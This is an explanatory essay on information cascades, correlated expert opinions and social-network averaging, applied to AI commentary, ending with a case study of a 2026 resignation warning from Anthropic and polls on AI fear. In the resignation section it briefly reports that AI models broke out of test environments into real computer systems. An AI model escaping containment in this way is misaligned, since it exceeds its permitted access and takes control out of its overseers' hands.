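Suppose that everyone in Ann's group goes against their own test only when the odds favour doing so by at least 2 to 1, as Weizsäcker's average participant did, and that they all know this about one another. When Bob's test conflicts with Ann's, he now sticks with his own instead of tossing a coin. Two thumbs up therefore mean that both tests went well, which puts the odds in favour of the claim at 2.33 × 2.33, or about 5.4 to 1. If Carol's test went badly, the odds are still 2.33 to 1 in favour, so she copies Ann and Bob. A cascade still starts, but it rests on slightly better evidence, and about 84% of groups get the right answer instead of 75%.

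A little stubbornness therefore helps the group. People who overrate their own evidence also help, because they act on it and so reveal it to everyone after them, though they may hurt their own chances of being right. But stubbornness doesn't protect the group against a respected first speaker. In the earlier example, the follower with a bad test had odds of 2.15 to 1 in the researcher's favour, above both Weizsäcker's threshold and the lower one that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found. On these numbers, even people who copy too little in the laboratory would copy the researcher. The thresholds are averages, so some people would still follow their own evidence.

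People can also count the same evidence more than once. The example assumes that Carol knows Bob had seen Ann's thumb, and that Dan knows Carol's thumb is uninformative, which is a lot to expect of someone scrolling through replies. In *Rational and Naive Herding*, Eyster and Rabin analyse people who assume that each earlier choice reflects only that person's own information. Such people give the first few speakers far too much weight, because they treat each copy as new evidence. They can become fully confident of something false, and watching others can even leave them worse off on average.

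A reader can give each copier very little weight and still end up much too confident. If a reader assigns each repost a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, a hundred reposts will multiply the odds by 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, even if all hundred people copied the first post without looking at the evidence. Laboratory participants who see only a handful of earlier guesses have less opportunity to make this mistake than people who see a counter with thousands of likes.

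### Reasons, probabilities and likes

The basic theory lets people express only two opinions. Researchers discussing AI can say much more, and this can prevent a strict cascade. Suppose the famous researcher's followers post probabilities instead of likes. A follower whose test went well will say 88%, and one whose test went badly will say 68%. Both think the claim is probably true, but the next reader can tell from the number how the test went. If the first three followers all have bad tests, they will say 68%, 54% and 38%, so by the third post the group thinks the claim is probably false. If they could only like the researcher's post, all three would have liked it, and so would every follower after them.

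This works best when the scale is fine enough. An example in the 2021 survey shows that adding a single option for doubt can make things worse. People answer 0 for "false", 1 for "true" or ½ for "unsure", and the penalty is the square of the error. Someone whose test makes the claim 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.30 for answering 1 and 0.25 for answering ½. They answer ½, and so would someone with the opposite test result, so the next person learns nothing from the answer. With four evenly spaced options, 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the first person would answer ⅔ after a good test and ⅓ after a bad one, and everyone would learn the result. A research community whose standard response to every announcement is "interesting, let's wait and see" may fail to learn for the same reason as the group with three options.

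Reasons are better still, because readers can use them even if they distrust the conclusion. In the Erdős affair, Bloom replied to Weil by explaining what the label "open" meant on his own website, so readers didn't have to compare the two men's standing. His reply also shows that a late speaker with unusually good information can break a cascade. He knew more about those ten labels than Weil did, so Weil's seniority gave Bloom no reason to go along.

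Much of this detail disappears as people pass a post on. Someone who reposts a long technical assessment with one approving word may have checked all of it or none of it. Karpathy gave detailed reasons in October 2025 for finding coding agents unhelpful in his own project, but the word that spread was "slop". *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (Krishnamurthy, Gharehshiran and Hamdi, 2014) treats ratings, recommendations and votes as low-resolution versions of what people have observed. Doubt is usually lost first, and a count of likes doesn't distinguish a follower who is 68% confident from one who is 88% confident.

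Krishnamurthy and colleagues also describe how people can mistake their own influence on others for independent confirmation. A diner gives a restaurant a poor rating. A second diner reads it, visits and also gives a poor rating, partly because of the first. The first diner takes the second rating as confirmation and posts again. Similarly, a researcher who makes a bold claim about an AI model and then sees colleagues repeat it can become more confident without any new evidence.

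Online discussion differs from the theory in other ways too. People can choose when to speak, change their minds in public or say nothing. The option to say nothing may matter most. In Ann's group everybody has to vote, but on X the follower at 88% is probably keener to post than the one at 68%, so the selection effect that favours the most impressed researchers applies here too. And no one can calculate real followers' odds this precisely, because nobody knows how accurate their tests are or how much they overlap. The theory can explain how agreement can be uninformative, but on its own it can't show that any particular online consensus arose this way.

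### Why a cascade can break suddenly

A strict cascade rests on very little evidence no matter how many people join it, so a small amount of public evidence can end it. Suppose a million people have followed Ann and Bob and posted a thumbs-up. Someone then publishes a bad test result. The test is right only 60% of the time, which makes it weaker than anyone's private test, but the result lowers the odds from 3.05 to about 2.03 to 1. The next person whose own test goes badly divides those odds by 2.33, gets odds below even and posts a thumbs-down. People are now using their own tests again, so the group can learn again.

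The famous researcher's cascade is somewhat harder to break. A bad result from a public test that is right 70% of the time lowers the odds from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, so a follower whose own test also gives a bad result will disagree with the researcher. This works even though the public test is much less accurate than the researcher's judgment. A public test that is right only 65% of the time would not be enough.

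Public evidence that keeps arriving, even rarely, helps a group considerably. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated this effect in 1992 for private signals that are right 75% of the time and occasional public signals that are equally accurate. With no public signals, the 1,000th person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

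Once a cascade is under way, new public evidence helps everyone, because they were learning nothing by copying each other. But weak evidence that arrives before anyone has spoken can start a cascade. If a company publishes a test result on launch day that is slightly more accurate than people's own tests, everyone follows it and disregards their own tests, just as they would if a famous researcher had spoken first. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of early medical reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol, which set off a fad that a later study ended.

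Their possible example of a reversal comes from a village in New Mexico, where researchers followed 84 farmers after the arrival of a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share of farmers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. This shows how quickly a popular choice can collapse, but it is weak evidence for a cascade, because each farmer may have started planting the corn for its yield and stopped after eating it, without copying anyone.

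Cascades break easily only if people know how little evidence the agreement rests on. The people who come after Carol can work out that a million thumbs reflect the evidence of two people at most. Eyster and Rabin's naive reader thinks they reflect the evidence of a million, so one mediocre test won't change their mind. Correcting that reader takes either very strong evidence or an explanation of where the agreement came from.

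### Repetition makes claims seem likelier

In a strict cascade, people's beliefs stop changing once the copying starts. After the thousandth repetition, the famous researcher's followers still think the odds are 4 to 1 before considering their own tests. In real life, though, claims often seem more plausible the more often people hear them. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, called this an *availability cascade*, after the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

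Kuran and Sunstein illustrate the effect of media coverage with deer. In 1996 American drivers had about 500,000 collisions with deer, which killed 100 people and seriously injured many more. Newspapers and television gave far more attention to industrial waste dumps, and they argue that this is why most Americans considered the dumps much more dangerous. Few people had calculated either risk, and many could easily remember a frightening report about a dump.

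Hearing one person repeat a claim can even have the same effect as hearing a second person agree with it. Psychologists have found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have heard it before. So a researcher who says every week that AI progress has stalled, or that superintelligence is two years away, may become more convincing without offering any new evidence.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who understand this and try to start such cascades to advance an agenda. Their examples include corporations that publicise a few enormous damages awards and environmental groups that publicise disasters. An AI company that promotes its most impressive demonstration does much the same thing, as does a campaigner who keeps citing one chatbot's alarming reply. The claims may still be true, and these campaigns can do good by drawing attention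 to a neglected problem. Kuran and Sunstein chose their main cases because they thought the public had overreacted, so their article can't show how often availability cascades mislead people.

### Agreeing to protect a reputation

People may also agree in public while privately disagreeing. Kuran and Sunstein call the spread of this behavior from person to person a *reputational cascade*, and they think most availability cascades combine it with copying others for information. One cause is that people usually have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the prevailing view. A researcher who finds a celebrated new model unremarkable, or a celebrated debunking unfair, may stay quiet to avoid an afternoon of arguing, which makes the prevailing view look a little more unanimous.

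Professionals can also protect their reputations by copying each other. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed this with a model in which managers imitate other managers and ignore their own information. Some managers are smart and others dumb, and nobody knows which, including the managers. Smart managers get useful information about an investment and dumb ones get noise. Employers later see what each manager chose and how the investment turned out.

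Scharfstein and Stein assume that smart managers tend to see the same things, and so make the same mistakes. Two managers who lose money on the same investment could then both be smart and unlucky. If only one of them invested, it looks more likely that at least one was following noise. The manager who decides second therefore has a reason to copy the first, even if their own information favors the opposite choice. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums this up as "Share the blame." An AI researcher who joins a wrong consensus can likewise say later that everybody was surprised, an excuse that someone who was wrong alone doesn't have.

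Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that this assumption about shared mistakes is usually unnecessary. A manager who wants to look smart wants to back whatever turns out to be right. If the first manager's choice makes one outcome more likely than not, even after the second manager considers their own information, copying is also the best way to look smart. The calculation is essentially the same as Carol's, but the motive and the possible harm are different.

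A manager who cares only about looking smart will back an investment with a 60% chance of success, even if failure would cost the investors three times what success would earn them. An investor with the same information would refuse. Commentators are in a similar position to the manager, because they get credit for being right and rarely bear the consequences of being wrong. A commentator who is 60% sure that a new AI tool is reliable may gain from saying so in a post, but that post may be a terrible basis for a hospital's decision to depend on the tool.

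Reputation can also push people away from the crowd, as Laster and colleagues found with economic forecasters. By contrast, Devenow and Welch (1996) describe managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them. People probably break from the crowd when they would gain more from being the only one right than they would lose from being the only one wrong. An independent commentator building an audience therefore has more reason to stand out than an employee whose vice president has just announced a breakthrough.

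Weil's colleagues may have believed his announcement because of his position, or because they had seen the claim several times that weekend. They may also have doubted it privately but gone along because they didn't want to contradict him. They deleted their posts after Bloom replied, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, since people who had been fooled and people who had gone along would both have wanted to remove them.

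An anonymous poll could distinguish some of these cases. If people answer much as they post, they probably believe what they are saying, and better evidence should change their minds. If they are far more doubtful in private, new evidence may do little, because they already doubt the claim. They lack a safe way to say so, and publishing the poll would help by showing them how many others share their doubts.

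## Why many agreeing voices may add little

People can make the same mistake without copying one another. Suppose ten researchers watch a company demonstrate a new AI model, and each praises it before reading what the others wrote. This isn't a cascade, because nobody saw an earlier verdict. But if the company chose tasks that the model does well, all ten will tend to overrate it, and an eleventh viewer probably would too.

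*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of overlapping sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. When the sources are people's judgments, that smaller number is the *effective number of voices*.

### Counting overlapping judgments

Suppose each of *n* researchers scores the model out of 10, and each score is the model's true merit plus an error. The errors average zero and all have the same variance, σ². The correlation *r* between any two researchers' errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. At *r* = 0.5, half of each person's error variance comes from something they all share, such as the company's choice of tasks, and half from individual taste and luck.

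The variance of the total score is the sum of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms, each equal to *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *k* independent scores has a variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives

effective number of voices = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent voices. As the number of researchers grows, this value approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so a group with a correlation of 0.5 can never be worth more than two independent voices.

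| Number of people | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Clemen and Winkler point out that when sources are dependent, the value of each additional one can fall very rapidly. If another 990 people watch the same demonstration as the ten researchers, the effective number of independent voices rises only from 1.8 to 2.0. Adding just one person who tests the model on unrelated tasks of their own instead raises it from 1.8 to 2.8, as long as the reader gives that person about 35% of the total weight. If five of the ten researchers watched one demonstration and five watched another with unrelated flaws, they would count as 3.3 independent voices.

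Shared errors also make a group look more reliable than it is. Suppose each researcher's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. At *r* = 0.5, the shared part of the error moves all ten scores together, so the spread of the scores understates the researchers' real errors. A reader who assumed independence and used that spread to estimate the error would expect the average to be off by about 0.3 points, but the real figure is 1.1. At *r* = 0.9, the scores are even closer together, and the reader would expect an error of about 0.15 points when the real figure is 1.4.

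The same mistake inflates odds. Suppose each researcher's verdict alone would double a reader's odds that the model is a breakthrough. Ten identical verdicts should then multiply those odds by about 3.5, not by 1,024, if the researchers' errors follow a bell curve.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI commentators, and it must vary from one event to the next. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair overlaps equally, which is never quite true. But the correlation doesn't have to be high for extra voices to add little. At *r* = 0.1, a thousand people provide less information than ten independent ones.

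### When people average one another's opinions

The ten researchers will probably also talk to one another. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of this. Everyone starts with a number, such as the probability that a claim is true. In each round, people replace their number with a weighted average of their own and other people's numbers from the previous round, using weights that never change. If each person's opinion can reach everyone else, directly or through other people, the opinions normally converge on a consensus. That consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and a person's weight in it is called their influence.

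People in DeGroot's model share their exact opinions, which convey more than the yes-or-no choices in a simple cascade. But they always fail to account for having heard the same information before.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when such people reach the right answer. They assumed that the starting opinions are correct on average and have independent errors, so a plain average of a large group would be almost exactly right. They proved that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if, and only if, the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps a fixed share of the influence, adding more people cannot cancel out that person's error, because it keeps the same weight in the consensus.

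One of their examples is a star-shaped network, with a famous researcher at the hub and followers who don't listen to one another. Suppose that each follower puts half their weight on the researcher and half on their own opinion. The researcher keeps half and spreads the other half evenly over the followers. Let *s* be the researcher's influence, so that the followers together have 1 − *s*. The researcher's influence comes from the weight that people put on the researcher, multiplied by those people's own influence. The researcher contributes ½*s* and the followers contribute ½(1 − *s*), so

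*s* = ½*s* + ½(1 − *s*)

and *s* = ½. The number of followers doesn't appear in the equation, so the researcher has half of all influence whether there are ten followers or ten million.

Suppose the researcher gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and 100 followers give it 40% on average. A plain average of all 101 people would be a little over 40%. In the star, all 101 end up at 60%, and the consensus would still be 60% with a million followers. The effective number of voices behind the 101 matching answers is 1 divided by the sum of everyone's squared influence, which is just under four.

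The researcher's influence depends on how much the researcher and the followers listen to each other. If followers put a weight *a* on the researcher, and the researcher puts a total weight *b* on them, the researcher's influence is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If each side gives the other only 1% of its weight, the researcher's opinion will still end up determining half of the followers' opinion, though it will take much longer. If the followers give 10% and the researcher gives 90%, the researcher's influence falls to 10%, and a large crowd can be worth nearly 100 voices instead of four. A prominent person who reads replies and changes their mind therefore does less damage to the group's judgment than one who only broadcasts.

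People can also be very influential without a large audience. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, people form a long line. Each person puts three-quarters of their weight on the person in front and a quarter on the person behind, except that the person at the front keeps three-quarters for themselves. Only one other person listens directly to the person at the front, who still ends up with about two-thirds of all influence. Similarly, a researcher with 500 followers may be very influential if one of those followers is someone everyone else reads.

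Equal influence is not always best. Golub and Jackson make an exception for opinion leaders whose information outweighs everybody else's. In the star with 100 followers, the researcher should have exactly half the influence if their typical error is a tenth of a follower's. Half is far too much if the researcher is only somewhat better informed. With a million followers, the researcher's error would have to be a thousandth of a follower's to justify the same share.

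A group can reach consensus quickly without having learned well. If everyone listens only to one person, the group agrees after a single round and is as wrong as that person was. Giving everyone equal weight also produces agreement after a single round, and a large group will then be nearly right, provided its members' initial errors are independent. If they all watched the same misleading demonstration, they will agree on the error it gave them.

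### Two experiments with different conclusions

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or neither.

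When students could see one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an official who consulted the group afterwards would have been less likely to find the truth near the middle of its estimates.

This surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work in which people improved their estimates after seeing statistics or arguments from the rest of their group. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola varied who could see whom. They recruited people online and put them into groups of 40 to estimate things like the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Participants answered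 alone, saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and revised twice.

In the decentralised groups, each person was connected to four others. In the centralised, star-shaped groups, one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer. Control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The results below come from Becker (2018), a dissertation with the same title that includes a version of the study.

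| Group | Error of the group's average after two revisions |
|---|---|
| Decentralised | 10% lower |
| Star, when the central person pulled the group towards the truth | 43% lower |
| Star, when the central person pulled the group away from the truth | 19% higher |
| Control | No significant change |

Individual errors in the decentralised groups also fell by 23% on average, even though the spread of answers fell by 43%. The group's average improved because people who started closer to the truth changed their answers less, and so pulled the others towards them. If everyone had given others' answers the same weight, the average would have barely changed.

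Across all the star groups, the gains and losses cancelled out. An inaccurate central person could still help. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a central answer of 120 is further off than the average but still pulls it in the right direction, while an answer of 70 pulls it further away. Participants knew nothing about the shape of their network, so the central person's influence came entirely from everyone else seeing that person's answer, not from fame or credentials.

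Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Centralisation explains much of why social influence sometimes helps and sometimes harms, since the decentralised and star groups did the same tasks and got very different results. But it can't explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no gain, because their groups were already decentralised, with everyone seeing the same information about everyone else. Becker argues that their experiment was too small to detect the improvement, and supports this with simulations based on their data. Lorenz and colleagues do report that the group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw averages.

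The effect of social influence also depends on the kind of question. The true number of murders was 198, and most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses raised the average first answer to 838. A student who guessed 100 and then saw a very high average might revise upwards and become more accurate, even though the average was badly wrong. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* therefore treats the pattern of first guesses as another reason why experiments disagree.

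In both experiments, people's answers converged when they saw one another's, and the convergence was much larger than any gain in the group's accuracy. The star network is probably more relevant to AI news, because a few accounts supply so much of what people on X read. Unlike the central people in the experiment, prominent researchers aren't chosen at random, so on technical questions they should pull their readers towards the truth more often. But when they are wrong, having a large audience doesn't protect the group from their error.

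### Whether the number of experts matters

Philosophers have debated whether someone who can't judge the evidence should side with twenty experts who accept a claim over five who reject it. In 2001 Alvin Goldman argued that the number of experts on each side isn't enough to decide. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers give an outsider no more reason to accept a claim than the guru alone does.

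Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios. Suppose a guru accepts 80% of the true claims in some field and 20% of the false ones, so that the guru's acceptance of a claim has a likelihood ratio of 4. To find out what a follower's agreement adds, ask how likely the follower is to agree with the guru when the guru is right, and divide by how likely the follower is to agree when the guru is wrong. (The figures are invented.)

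| Second person | Agrees when the guru is right | Agrees when the guru is wrong | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Follower who copies at random | 80% | 80% | 4 |
| Follower who catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 6 |
| Independent expert as good as the guru | 80% | 20% | 16 |

Goldman's argument also applies to followers who copy a guru at random rather than out of blind loyalty. Such a follower often fails to repeat the guru's view, but does so just as often when the guru is right as when the guru is wrong. Goldman called this person a "non-discriminating reflector", and their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

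Critics such as Jennifer Lackey replied that real experts are rarely like this. An expert who relies on a colleague usually has some reason to trust that colleague and will notice if a claim conflicts with what they already know. Choosing whom to follow can also take skill. If many competent people have separately decided that a researcher is worth listening to, their trust is evidence about the researcher, though weaker evidence about any particular claim.

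This reply fits Goldman's arithmetic, since an expert who catches some errors is the third person in the table. The disagreement is mostly about how common such experts are. According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, philosophers on both sides of a similar dispute had not estimated how much harm dependence does. The cascade example allows a rough estimate. Its 101 followers were each right 65% of the time, and their majority was almost always right when they judged independently. If on half of all questions they all copy one person who is also right 65% of the time, the majority is right about 82% of the time. This suggests that dependence can make a majority much less reliable and still leave it more reliable than any one member.

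In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes asking whether, before hearing from the experts, one should have expected them to agree. Readers can apply this test without knowing who copied whom. If the agreement was certain in advance, Barnett argues, two or even twenty experts provide no more evidence than one. When an AI company launches a model, anyone can predict that its executives will praise it and that some long-standing critics will call it hype. Twenty executives praising the launch therefore provide little more evidence than one, and the same goes for twenty of those critics dismissing it.

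Agreement that is hard to predict isn't always stronger evidence. If a follower copies a guru 80% of the time, nobody can be sure in advance that the follower will agree on a given claim, but that agreement still adds nothing. A person's agreement is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

### Signs of a shared source

Readers of AI commentary can't calculate *r*, but they can often tell whether several people are relying on the same source. A shared mistake is one of the best clues, because two people may each look up the same correct fact but are unlikely to make the same unusual error independently. Several OpenAI employees repeated the claim that GPT-5 had solved Erdős problems. They had all misunderstood the same label, which suggests that the claim had spread among them and that they had not each checked the solutions. Distinctive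 phrases that several people repeat can also be clues, as can shared screenshots like those that spread from Moltbook.

It also helps to trace links and quotations to their source. Five news articles about a new model may all rely on one company's blog post, and ten researchers may be discussing a single chart from it. Timing is another clue, because anyone who reacts within minutes of a launch has either read only the announcement or had early access. Early testers may have learned a lot about the model, but they got access from the same company and may have tried the same unfinished version.

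People with evidence of their own can usually give details that nobody else has. Karpathy, for example, complained that coding agents kept trying to replace his synchronisation routine, a detail he could hardly have picked up from general chatter. If three programmers describe different failures in different projects and reach the same verdict, their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among three people who all call the model "slop" and give no examples. When someone gives no details, a reader can ask what they tried and what went wrong.

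Even people who work separately may share an assumption. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics may all have expected progress to continue at a familiar pace, and no link or repeated phrase would have revealed that. A reader who finds no common source should lower their estimate of the overlap, but not to zero.

A claim can be true even if everyone repeating it relies on the same source. Most later accounts of the Erdős affair relied on Bloom's explanation of his own label and added very little to it, but readers who believed them were right.

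## What one viral resignation changed

A statement can reach a huge audience without changing many minds. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a useful test of whether public attention changes opinion, because it drew far more attention than earlier warnings from inside AI companies, and pollsters had already been asking Americans about AI for years.

### What Coxon claimed

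*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

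He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This describes what researchers think, but most readers will have also taken it as a claim about how dangerous AI is. His colleagues could confirm from personal knowledge what researchers think. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

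These replies are strong evidence about opinion inside Anthropic but much weaker evidence that the opinion is right, because the four men worked for the same company and had presumably seen much of the same research. People who fear AI may also be more likely to join a company that advertises its caution. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, whereas Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, which was about four years away.

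Anyone who followed surveys of the field already knew about this belief. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Nobody has published their value, but Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

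In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. This is much milder than his statement in the thread that "Neither company is acting responsibly", and far fewer people will have read the interview.

### Why this warning and not the others

The thread had over 115 million views by the day after he posted it. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that it had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can account for several views. A hundred million people would have been about four-fifths of X's daily mobile users.

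Even so, earlier warnings got far fewer views than Coxon's thread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's thread got at least 16 times as many views as Leike's post and about 100 times as many as Sharma's. Fame can't explain the difference, because Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger, was far better known than Coxon.

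This episode was unusual partly because colleagues who still worked at the company openly voiced their support. It is hard to say how much they helped the thread spread, because it was already spreading when they replied, and its success may have prompted them. The forfeited shares can't explain the early spread, since Axios reported them only after the thread had passed 100 million views.

The timing also helped. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Leike had no comparable example in 2024. Marks cited these break-ins in support of Coxon. They show that models can do serious things nobody asked for, but not how likely extinction is.

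Lichtenberg puts more weight on hostility to data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers. Three polling and research organisations found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity bills. People who already resent the industry may well be more willing to pass on a warning about it. But in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. The signatories were more senior than Coxon, and the public was already hostile to data centres, yet Lichtenberg counts the letter among the episodes that fell short of Coxon's resignation. Perhaps one man leaving his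 job makes a better story than an open letter.

Some of Coxon's critics suspected a coordinated campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports accusations that people who warn about AI are running a paid influence operation. Johnston sides with those giving the warnings, but concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to get that message to the public. Coordination would explain how quickly the supporting posts appeared, but so would AI researchers reading one another's posts on X all day.

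Luck is the hardest explanation to rule out. Lichtenberg suggests that the thread set off an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and notes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Early luck helped decide which songs became hits in the Music Lab experiment, and it may also have helped Coxon's thread spread. If Sharma's post had caught on in February, commentators would have found reasons to explain its success too. Any ranking of these explanations is guesswork, because the thread happened only once.

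### Whether more people came to believe it

Polls taken after the thread found widespread fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. At the end of the month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

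These figures each capture opinion at only one point, and earlier polls had found much the same, though the "now" in Landymore's headline suggests a change. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% called AI an existential threat, Business Insider reported at the time.

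Comparing polls that asked different questions can produce almost any trend. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*). In October, 64% said so in an AP-NORC poll (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Compared directly, these figures would suggest that Coxon had calmed people down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five polls from 2026 that each worded the question differently, with answers from 55% to 77%.

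To measure a change in opinion, pollsters must repeat a question in the same words, and Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI is rare. YouGov has one of the few relevant series, in which it asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It first asked a very large sample in April 2023 and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024.

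| Interviews | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

Concern fell seven points between the last two polls, about twice what chance would normally produce. The fall came in a year when Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left the company amid disputes over safety, so prominent departures evidently don't guarantee rising concern. YouGov found that concern rose again between March and June 2025, more than a year before Coxon's thread.

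The newest figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. But the rise among liberals could have happened at any point in those three years, and the interviews may have finished before Coxon posted anything.

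The question also measures belief only loosely. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still be concerned about it because it would be so terrible. Asking about likelihood has problems too. In the same 2023 research, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% thought the same of an alien invasion.

Two other pollsters repeated a question close enough to the thread to be useful, although neither asked about extinction. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 adults, in a survey that ended on 20 September, said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin on the difference is about four (3 × √2), and the true change could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. In Quinnipiac's September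 poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March.

A persuasive thread could easily have an effect too small to show up in poll results like these. Suppose, hypothetically, that a quarter of American adults heard Coxon's warning and it changed the minds of one in ten of them, which would be a remarkable success. The national result would move by 2.5 points, a change that can't be reliably distinguished from chance in a poll of 1,277 people.

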